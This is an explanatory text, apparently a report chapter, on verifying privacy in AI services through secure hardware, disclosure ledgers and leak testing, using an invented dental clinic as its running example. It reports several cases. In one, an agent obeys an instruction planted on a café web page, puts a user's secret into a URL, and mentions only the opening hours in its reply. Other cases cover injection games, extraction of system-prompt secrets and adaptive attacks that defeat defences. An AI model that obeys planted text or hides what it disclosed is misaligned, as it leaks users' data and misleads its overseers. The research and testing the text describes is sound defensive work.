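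Five queries can still carry 500 characters, enough for a list of medicines. In its list of threats, the white paper dismisses prompt injection on the ground that features built on the system share no data with anyone else. That was reasonable for summaries, but not for a feature with web search, because an instruction planted in a search result could affect the next query. The paper's limit on the number of queries is partly a defence against this.

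### Physical attacks on secure processors

In 2025 researchers published Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, three attacks on secure processors. In each, someone with physical access to the server attaches a small device to its memory. WireTap and TEE.fail exploit patterns in the encrypted data passing through the device, while Battering RAM redirects memory addresses so that the attacker can capture encrypted data and replay it. According to SecurityWeek, TEE.fail works against the latest Intel and AMD protections and breaks the attestation of Nvidia's graphics processors, which relies on those protections. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researchers used TEE.fail to extract private signing keys, and that there was no evidence of anyone using it outside the laboratory.

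An attacker with a stolen attestation key could forge the report that Ana's phone relies on. Her phone would then accept an ordinary server as a protected one, and every later check would depend on the forged report.

In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel restated its position that its products are not meant to defend against physical attacks of this kind. AMD took the same position and said it planned no fix. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) objects that physical access is exactly the threat secure processors should withstand. KU Leuven (2025), whose researchers developed Battering RAM, adds that the weakness is in the hardware design and that maintenance staff or a government could carry out the attack without leaving a trace.

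How much the makers' exclusion matters to the clinic depends on the observer in its specification. It matters little if the observer is an intruder who breaks in over the internet, but it is serious if the observer is the provider itself, which may own the building and employ the people who open the servers. The guarantee "the provider cannot read Ana's messages" then weakens to "the provider cannot read them without tampering with its own machines".

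Apple's design accounts for physical attackers. Apple photographs the parts of each server in high resolution before sealing it, and an outside observer monitors the checks made after delivery. Requests pass through another company's relay, which hides their origin, and each device encrypts its request for only a few servers, so an attacker who breaks into one server gets a small share of the traffic and cannot target Ana's requests.

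Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced in June 2026 that the service would extend to Google's data centres, using Nvidia and Intel processors and a Google security chip. For parts that could leak user data, attestation there depends on at least two independent manufacturers, so one stolen key should not be enough to forge it. Apple also keeps a ledger of all the Google hardware in the service, and it can add entries but cannot change old ones unnoticed. Apple was still phasing in some of these protections at the time of the announcement.

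### CORDE: confine or declare

An assistant that files claims and searches the web has to send data out, so the clinic needs evidence of what data was sent as well as which program ran. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule called "confine or declare". Everything derived from a user's data stays inside the protected machine unless the system first makes a record, readable by the user, of its exact contents, its recipient and the reason for sending it. Derived data includes summaries, search queries and error reports. Sending the user an encrypted reply does not count as a disclosure.

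CORDE, their implementation, has two parts that run on separate secure processors. The inference service runs the model and the agent, and the ledger keeps the records. Suppose Ana asks the assistant to file an insurance claim for her extraction. The inference service sends the ledger the text of the claim, the insurer's name and the reason "to settle the patient's claim". The service contacts the insurer only after the ledger confirms that the record is stored.

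Shiina and colleagues demonstrated the rule on a successful attack. A user gave an agent an invented secret, told it not to send the secret anywhere and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's page contained a planted instruction to put the secret into a web address. The agent obeyed but mentioned only the opening hours in its reply. The user's records contained the full address, including the secret.

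The user reported this to the provider without revealing the secret. A second agent, inside the protected machine, read the saved conversation and identified the planted instruction. Its report, which left out the secret, went into the user's records before the provider received it.

#### Seven requirements and the split view

The system has to ensure that no data leaves without a record, and that nobody can hide a record afterwards. Shiina and colleagues divide this into seven requirements:

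| Requirement | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| The inference service discloses nothing until the ledger confirms a matching record | Data leaves without a record |
| The ledger confirms a record only after storing it permanently | A crash erases the record of data that has already left |
| A successful read returns all of the user's records, unaltered | The provider deletes or edits a record |
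| The ledger signs with a key of its own that never leaves it | Another ledger passes itself off as this one |
| The inference service uses one fixed ledger and truthfully reports that ledger's public key | Records go to a ledger the user never reads |
| The inference service never exports the key to saved conversations | The provider decrypts the conversations itself |
| The ledger gives that key only to inference services that run the expected software and use the same ledger | Another server opens a saved conversation and records its disclosures elsewhere |

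Several of these requirements address the split view. Suppose the provider runs two ledgers on the approved software. The assistant records the disclosure of Ana's treatment in one, and the provider shows Ana the other, which is empty. Both pass attestation, and neither contains an altered record. CORDE therefore identifies a ledger by its public key. Before Ana sends anything, her phone checks that the inference service reports the expected key. When she reads her records, the phone checks their signatures with the same key, so the empty ledger fails this check.

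The phone must also detect missing records. It sends a random number, and the ledger signs a reply containing that number, Ana's identity and the position of her latest record, say 18. Her phone then needs validly signed records for every position from 1 to 18. If any is missing, the read fails.

#### Types and the code checker

The inference service's agent program is written in Rust, whose compiler rejects code that uses a value in a way its type forbids. Ana's message enters the program as a "user value", which ordinary code cannot open. To send something out, the program must call a function that writes the record, waits for the ledger's confirmation and returns a "declared value". The functions that contact the outside world accept only declared values. They check that the recipient matches the record and use up the value, so one record cannot cover two disclosures. Anything that comes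 back becomes a new user value.

The agent still has to work with the text, for example to add search results to a prompt. It may do so inside a marked block of code, which can open only one user's values. Everything that leaves the block becomes a user value again, even a fixed word such as "yes", because the choice of word may depend on Ana's message. CORDE, like explicit secrecy, would let the assistant call a courier only for patients on blood thinners, but the call would appear in Ana's records.

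Code inside a block could also bypass the types by writing to a file or a network connection. A checker therefore examines the block and every function it calls, and rejects any write to something outside the block. The agent program has six such blocks with 184 lines of code. Including the library code they call, the check covered 41,622 statements in the compiler's internal form and took less than eight minutes. All six passed.

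The checker does not check the code inside the components that Shiina and colleagues chose to trust. These include the program that runs the model, the login system, and the code that sends data to tools and writes records to the ledger. Someone has to review these components by hand, and a mistake in one of them could let data out without a record.

#### Tests and results

Shiina and colleagues ran 723 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. They compared CORDE with the same agent running on the same protected hardware without records.

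| | Without records | With CORDE |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 153.66 seconds | 154.34 seconds |
| Tasks completed | 96 of 723 | 96 of 723 |
| Tool calls per task | 18.54 | 18.54 |

The records added 0.44% to the time. Each record took about 43 milliseconds, for a total of 0.8 seconds per task, and nearly all the remaining time went to the model. If a faster model finished the same task in 15 seconds, 0.8 seconds would be about 5% of the time. The low completion rate comes from the model and the agent's settings, since both versions made identical requests and failed on the same tasks. The ledger could store about 877 records a second, which Shiina and colleagues estimate is enough for 7,300 such tasks at once.

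The simulated services received 13,402 tool requests, and each one matched a ledger record, including the tool's name and the data sent to it. This is good evidence that the ledger recorded every tool call, but the simulated services would not have detected data leaving by another route.

The researchers also introduced faults. When they made the ledger fail to store a record, the system did not send the tool call or the message to the provider. Other tests tried to mix two users' data, send a declared value to the wrong recipient, and use a declared value twice, and the system rejected each attempt. The record-reading program rejected altered, missing and outdated records, as well as records from another user or ledger. Connections failed when the ledger's identity differed from the expected one. Shiina and colleagues do not present these tests as a formal proof, and the tests cover only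 the faults the researchers thought of.

#### What a record cannot do

CORDE does not prevent leaks. In the café demonstration, the secret had leaked before the user could read the record. The clinic would still need the readers rule or a similar check to block the request, and the ledger would show any requests the check missed. The guarantee also does not cover what an observer learns from timing or what a recipient does with the data afterwards, so the insurer could pass on Ana's claim without leaving a record.

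A complete record can also be unreadable. The provider could make the program declare text that only the provider can decrypt. Shiina and colleagues assume it would not, because the strange text would stay in the ledger as evidence. They also assume that the provider avoids causing users a visible error. These assumptions again describe the covert provider, and their weak point is proving blame. If the provider destroyed the ledger to hide a disclosure, Ana would see an error, but she could not tell it from an accidental crash. The clinic could reduce this risk by keeping its own copy of the records as they arrive.

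Someone also has to read the records, and at about 18 per task, Ana is unlikely to check them all. Software on her phone could search them for her name, insurance number and medicines, but it would miss paraphrases.

Records could also complicate safety monitoring. CORDE could list every signal that a system such as Private Safety Processing sends to the provider, but it would not limit how much the signals reveal in total. If the user is the attacker, the record of an alert would also warn them.

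The largest gap for the clinic is that CORDE assigns data to the user whose conversation it appears in, not to the person it describes. If the assistant fetches Ana's file while talking to Ben, the program treats it as Ben's data. Sending it to the insurer by mistake would create an entry in Ben's records, which Ana cannot read. Revealing it to Ben would create no entry, because a reply to the user is not a disclosure under the rule. To fix this, the clinic would have to name the person described in each entry, let that person read it, and count a reply as a disclosure whenever it draws on someone else's file.

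## Checking by experiment

A ledger like CORDE's lets Ana see a disclosure only after it has happened. An experiment can find a leak before any real patient uses the service, and the tester does not need the source code. The tester sends messages to a copy of the service that holds records of invented patients and examines everything that comes back.

### From a specification to a pair of runs

Ben's replies may depend on the other patients' records only through the list of free times. The clinic can turn this rule into a test:

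1. Make two copies of the records that differ only in one secret. Ana's ten o'clock appointment is an extraction in the first copy and a cleaning in the second.
2. Check that everything Ben may learn is the same in both, here the list of free times.
3. Send Ben's message to the service many times with each copy, and record every channel in the specification.
4. Ask whether an observer who has only these recordings can tell which copy produced them.

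Step 2 is easy to get wrong. If the clinic's calendar allows more time for an extraction, changing the treatment also changes which times are free, and the replies will differ for a permitted reason. *TUPLE-Bench* (2026), a privacy benchmark for models that make decisions, uses a program to check that the two halves of each pair differ only in the secret and that each permitted action costs the same in both.

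Software can also generate the pairs. In *Testing Noninterference, Quickly*, Hriţcu, Lampropoulos and Spector-Zabusky (2014) generated random programs for simple machines designed to keep secrets, and looked for pairs of runs that broke noninterference. They found counterexamples for more than 45 bugs, and their software shortened each one until a person could understand it. The clinic could generate thousands of calendars in the same way. When a pair of replies differed, it could delete patients one at a time until only those needed to cause the difference remained.

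Planted instructions complicate the test, because an attacker might get information that the assistant would have given out anyway. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, compares an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and safeguards but never obeys untrusted text. A leak counts only if the reference agent does not have it too. In one example, Alice's agent may send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker who emails the agent an order to send the calendar gains nothing new, since a genuine request would have worked too. Obtaining her password reset code by email does count as a leak. A concrete test for such a leak uses the same email with two different reset codes and compares the two messages that the attacker receives. Dongol used a proof checker to prove or refute security in this way for 25 small example agents. An agent that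 refuses every request also passes, so the tester has to check separately that the assistant does its job.

### Differences that have nothing to do with the secret

Two runs can differ even when the tester has changed nothing that should matter. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, ran one agent twice through 400 attacks on the same server, changing only a number that Python uses internally. This altered the order in which the agent saw its tools, and 59 attacks had a different result. Across seven agents, such a change altered up to 17% of an agent's results, but its overall rate of successful attacks moved by at most five percentage points because the changes largely cancelled out.

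The clinic should therefore first run its test with the same record on both sides, to learn how much the replies vary anyway. The tester then has to compare how often each wording appears with each record, because counting mismatched replies can miss a difference. Suppose the assistant chooses between two wordings, and uses the first 50% of the time if Ana has a cleaning and 60% of the time if she has an extraction. Two replies will differ half the time whether both runs use the cleaning or one uses the cleaning and the other the extraction.

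Runs that fail for technical reasons need their own category. Bounite and Iklassov found that when the model server rejected every request, the benchmark reported no successful attacks. A clinic that made the same mistake could pass its privacy test while its assistant was down.

### The observer's advantage

Step 4 needs a number. Let *J* be an observer who reads the recordings and guesses "extraction" or "cleaning". Its advantage is

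Adv(*J*) = Pr[*J* guesses "extraction" | extraction] − Pr[*J* guesses "extraction" | cleaning]

The observer's advantage is the same score that Sun and Xiao used for attacks on shared caches, where 0 means the observer does no better than guessing and 1 means the observer is always right. Suppose the assistant offers only nine o'clock in 80 of 100 runs with the extraction and in 5 of 100 runs with the cleaning. An observer who guesses "extraction" whenever the reply omits eleven o'clock has an advantage of 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75.

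The system satisfies the rule if no observer can achieve an advantage appreciably above 0. A test measures the advantage of only the observers someone tried, so a high advantage proves a leak, but a low one may mean that the observer was poor.

### Planted markers

The simplest observer searches for a marker, a unique string planted in the secret. The tester might add the invented reference "QX-7714-LM" to Ana's notes and then question the assistant as Ben. If the string appears in a reply, the assistant has disclosed something from her notes, because it would be very unlikely to produce that string by chance.

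If the string does not appear, the tester has learned much less, because the assistant may have disclosed Ana's condition without it, for example by telling Ben that the ten o'clock patient bleeds easily. El Yagoubi and colleagues used 1,000 labelled passages from their tests of AI agents to measure how much this kind of search misses.

| Method | Leaks found | Harmless passages flagged |
|---|---|---|
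| Search for planted markers | 8% | 0% |
| Markers plus patterns such as card numbers | 18% | 0.2% |
| Both, plus a language model that looks for paraphrases | 93.4% | 4.8% |

Models appear to have largely learned not to repeat obvious markers. If so, a marker test may make a system look safer than it would be with ordinary medical notes.

### AgentSecBench: a warning or a removal

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, use markers to compare defences for agents that read untrusted text. Their definition of security is a form of noninterference with permitted leakage. Let *O* be text that an attacker has written, *O*₀ a harmless text, *L* the function that lists what the policy lets through, and Bad an event such as the reply containing another customer's secret. The agent is secure up to ε if, whenever *L*(*O*) = *L*(*O*₀),

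|Pr[Bad | *O*] − Pr[Bad | *O*₀]| ≤ ε

The agent may use whatever the policy permits, but an attacker's text must not make the bad event noticeably more likely.

The benchmark has three games:

- Instruction game: a document that the user wants summarised ends with an order to print a marker.
- Retrieval game: a search returns another customer's record containing a marker, with a note telling the model to reveal it.
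- Tool game: the result of a tool call tells the model to use a tool that the policy forbids.

Alpay and Alpay tried six conditions, from no defence to a combination of everything. Each number below is how many of 16 attacks succeeded.

| Defence | Instruction game | Retrieval game | Tool game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 15 |
| Mark untrusted text as data | 1 | 9 | 11 |
| Delete suspicious lines | 0 | 2 | 0 |
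| Pass on only the permitted customer's records | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Remove forbidden tools from the text | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| All combined | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the model is told where the boundary lies, but the secret stays in the text it reads. In the fourth, the secret is removed before the model reads the text. In the retrieval game, the model revealed the other customer's marker nine times with the second row's setup and never with the fourth's.

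The benchmark also records whether the marker was still in the text when the model received it, which separates a defence that removed the secret from a model that happened not to repeat it. If *q* is the chance that the secret gets through to the model, the total risk is

risk = *q* × *p*(open) + (1 − *q*) × *p*(closed)

where *p*(open) is the chance of a leak when the model can see the secret and *p*(closed) is the chance when it cannot. For a random marker, *p*(closed) is close to zero because the model would have to invent the same string. Suppose the clinic's program wrongly includes Ana's record in one of Ben's conversations in 10,000, and the model then reveals it 20% of the time. The risk is one in 50,000. The clinic can measure *q* cheaply by searching the text that its program is about to send, without running the model at all.

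The rates are weak evidence about current assistants. The two models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, have only 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights. Of the 576 runs, 288 are harmless controls, and each cell of the table covers only eight tasks on each model. The difference between three leaks and nine is too small to show that marking text as data makes leaks more likely, and in the tool game marking went with fewer violations. We can learn almost nothing about the defences from the instruction game, since the undefended models never obeyed. The controls are also easy to pass, because a model cannot easily print a marker that its text does not contain. Putting a different marker in each copy would match the paired test more closely.

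### Leaked operator instructions

The clinic can test its hidden instructions the same way. In *Automating Prompt Leakage Attacks on Large Language Models Using Agentic Approach*, Sternak, Runje and colleagues (2025) define a system as secure against leaks if an attacker cannot tell an assistant with the original instructions from one whose instructions contain no sensitive information. They invented a car company whose instructions mentioned special discounts in Europe and Croatia, and made a second version that named the USA and Texas instead. They gave both versions to a language model acting as judge. It questioned one assistant without being told which version that assistant had, then answered "original", "sanitised" or "don't know".

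After 40 conversations with each version, the judge's advantage was 0.65 against an assistant with no protection, 0.225 when the instructions included basic protective wording, and 0.1 when a second model also filtered the replies. The 0.225 understates the problem, since Sternak and colleagues report that the assistant with only the protective wording still revealed confidential details in about 30% of the attacks.

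The last result is hard to distinguish from chance. An advantage of 0.1 is a difference of four verdicts in 40. Even if the judge gave the verdict "original" four times for the original assistant and never for the other, four such verdicts placed at random among the 80 conversations would all fall on that side about 6% of the time.

The second version of the instructions determines what the test measures. Sternak and colleagues reject an empty set of instructions, because the judge would notice that the assistant could no longer do its job, and recommend a plausible substitute. A substitute works for a door code, which should never affect a reply, but it fails for the clinic's instruction to promote whitening. If the second version promotes mouthguards, the judge can use the recommendations to tell the assistants apart, even though the clinic has decided to permit those recommendations. Both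 versions should promote whitening and differ only in what the clinic wants to hide, such as its profit on the treatment.

*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) describes a much larger test, in which each of 363 models available through OpenRouter received a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it. An AI agent, steered by a researcher, tried to extract the codes. It succeeded with 296 models, failed with 50 and could not test the other 17.

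A success shows only that the model revealed the code at least once. It doesn't show how often the model would do so, or whether it would treat a real password the same way. The catalogue includes older models and many that companies have specialised for uses such as role-play, so the share is a poor estimate for the newest models. The 50 failures don't prove safety, because they cover only the methods the agent tried, and the search for the exact code would have missed a partial or encoded one.

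### Audits of internal channels

All these tests check the final reply, which can contain no protected data even when agents have passed such data to one another. El Yagoubi and colleagues found this in 2,076 of 4,979 runs (41.7%), counting both messages between agents and entries in shared memory.

The 41.7% is the share of all runs, including those with no leak, in which the reply was clean but protected data leaked internally. But the paper describes it as the share of violations that an audit of replies alone would miss. Protected data leaked somewhere in 68.9% of runs, so such an audit would have missed about 60% of the runs with a leak. A clean reply with an internal leak occurred in 62.4% of health care runs and 24.6% of corporate runs.

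A defence can look effective in such an audit while internal leaks continue. On a smaller set of tasks, software that cleaned the final reply cut leaks in that reply from 48% to 1% but left the internal rate at 31%. A prototype that also filtered the messages between agents cut internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%.

The leak rates that El Yagoubi and colleagues report could be too high or too low, because the language model that detects paraphrases misses some leaks and also flags 4.8% of harmless passages. They call the rates lower bounds, which accounts only for the missed leaks. If a run had ten harmless messages and the errors were independent, it would have a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. But an expert who reviewed 100 of the detected leaks confirmed 94, so false alarms probably do not account for most of the result.

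Since the benchmark also counts copies that no outsider reads, the clinic should weigh each internal leak by who can read the channel. A needless copy of Ana's notes in a log that only the dentist can open is less serious than one in a claim sent to the insurer.

The clinic's own program handles the tool calls, logs and memory files, so the clinic can audit these channels directly. It could plant a different marker in each invented patient's record, run a day of ordinary requests and search everything the program wrote or sent. Any marker it finds identifies the patient, and the file or message containing it identifies the channel.

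### What a clean test still allows

Suppose the clinic has 1,000 independent test conversations and finds no leak. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. The clinic can rule out, at 95% confidence, any rate that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. Solving

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

gives *p* ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%. At that rate, a million conversations would contain about 3,000 leaks. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives a shortcut for samples larger than 30: after *n* trials with no harmful event, the upper limit is 3/*n*. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the clinic would need about three million clean conversations.

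The limit applies only to leaks that the test can detect. If the clinic searches for markers and the search finds 8% of leaks, as in El Yagoubi and colleagues' test, the limit on all leaks is 0.3% ÷ 0.08, or about 3.7%. That would allow about 37,000 leaks in a million conversations. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out more generally that a rate is meaningful only under a fixed scoring rule, since a stricter judge counts more events.

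The test questions also have to resemble those that patients will ask. One of the 1,000 questions might cause a leak 2% of the time. If the clinic asks that question once, it has a 98% chance of seeing no leak, but the question could cause many leaks if patients ask it often.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each question produces the bad behaviour, even when no bad reply has appeared. The highest probabilities follow a regular trend as the number of questions grows, so the researchers fit a line to the top ten and extend it. When they used 900 questions to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecasts concerned dangerous instructions and similar behaviour, not leaks of records, and the method assumes that the later questions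 come from the same source as the earlier ones.

### Attackers who learn from each reply

The calculation for 1,000 conversations treats them as independent draws with one fixed leak rate. That assumption fails when somebody is trying to cause a leak, because an attacker reads each reply and chooses the next message accordingly. *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents* (2025) describes attackers who probe cautiously, notice a partial disclosure and return with a more pointed question. If Ben learns from his first 50 messages that the assistant will discuss "the ten o'clock patient", his 51st is much more likely to cause a leak than his first.

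A thousand messages from one such attacker are therefore closer to one trial than to a thousand. *Cortex* (2026), a report on coding agents, counts a whole adaptive attack as a single trial with a fixed budget. If the clinic hires ten testers who each send 100 messages and none finds a leak, it has ten trials. It can then be 95% confident only that such testers would succeed at most 26% of the time.

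Even this limit applies only to attackers like the ones hired. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) tested 12 published defences against planted instructions and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. For most of them, the original papers had reported almost no successful attacks. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The clinic's report should state what its testers knew, how many messages they could send and whether they could change their methods, because "no leaks in 1,000 attempts" does not show how capable the attackers were.

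For Ben's question, the clinic can focus its testing on the short program that lists the free times, since no attack on the model can extract records it never receives.

### Lower bounds on privacy loss

Attacks can also test a claim of differential privacy. Let TPR be the chance that an attacker says "Ana is in the data" when she is, and FPR the chance that it says so when she is not. Differential privacy requires

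TPR ≤ exp(ε) · FPR + δ

so an attack with known error rates proves that

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) ÷ FPR)

Suppose the clinic publishes how many patients take blood thinners and claims ε = 0.5. The noise it adds should average 1/ε, or 2, in size, but a programmer multiplied by ε instead of dividing, so the noise averages 0.5. The true count is 120 with Ana and 119 without her. A tester runs the program 1,000 times on each version and guesses that Ana is included whenever the result is 120 or more. With the type of noise usually added to counts, this happens in about 500 of the runs with her and 68 of the runs without her. The natural logarithm of the ratio gives ε ≈ 2. After allowing for chance, the tester can say with 95% confidence that ε is at least 1.7, which refutes the claim of 0.5.

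Repeating a count 1,000 times costs almost nothing, but training a language model 1,000 times would be far too expensive. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) contrasts the early audits, which trained many models, with a later method that trains one. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes how the later method works:

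1. The auditor prepares many planted examples and chooses a random subset of them.
2. The developer trains one model on its ordinary data plus that subset.
3. The auditor guesses which examples were in the training data, and may skip the doubtful ones.
4. The number of guesses and the number that were right determine a lower bound on ε.

If δ is zero, each guess has at most an exp(ε) ÷ (1 + exp(ε)) chance of being right, which gives the 73% limit on Ben's guess when ε is 1. An auditor who gets 90 of 100 guesses right can conclude with 95% confidence that ε is at least 1.6. The guesses are not independent, because the model trains on all the planted examples together. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), an auditing tool, warns that this breaks the assumption behind one common way of calculating confidence intervals. The one-run method therefore needs a bound that allows for the dependence.

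Such bounds can be far below the claimed ε. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) reports audits of image classifiers trained with four kinds of planted example. At ε = 1, every kind gave a lower bound close to zero, and the results varied widely between runs. Both a correct program and a faulty one whose error the planted examples were too weak to expose would produce such results.
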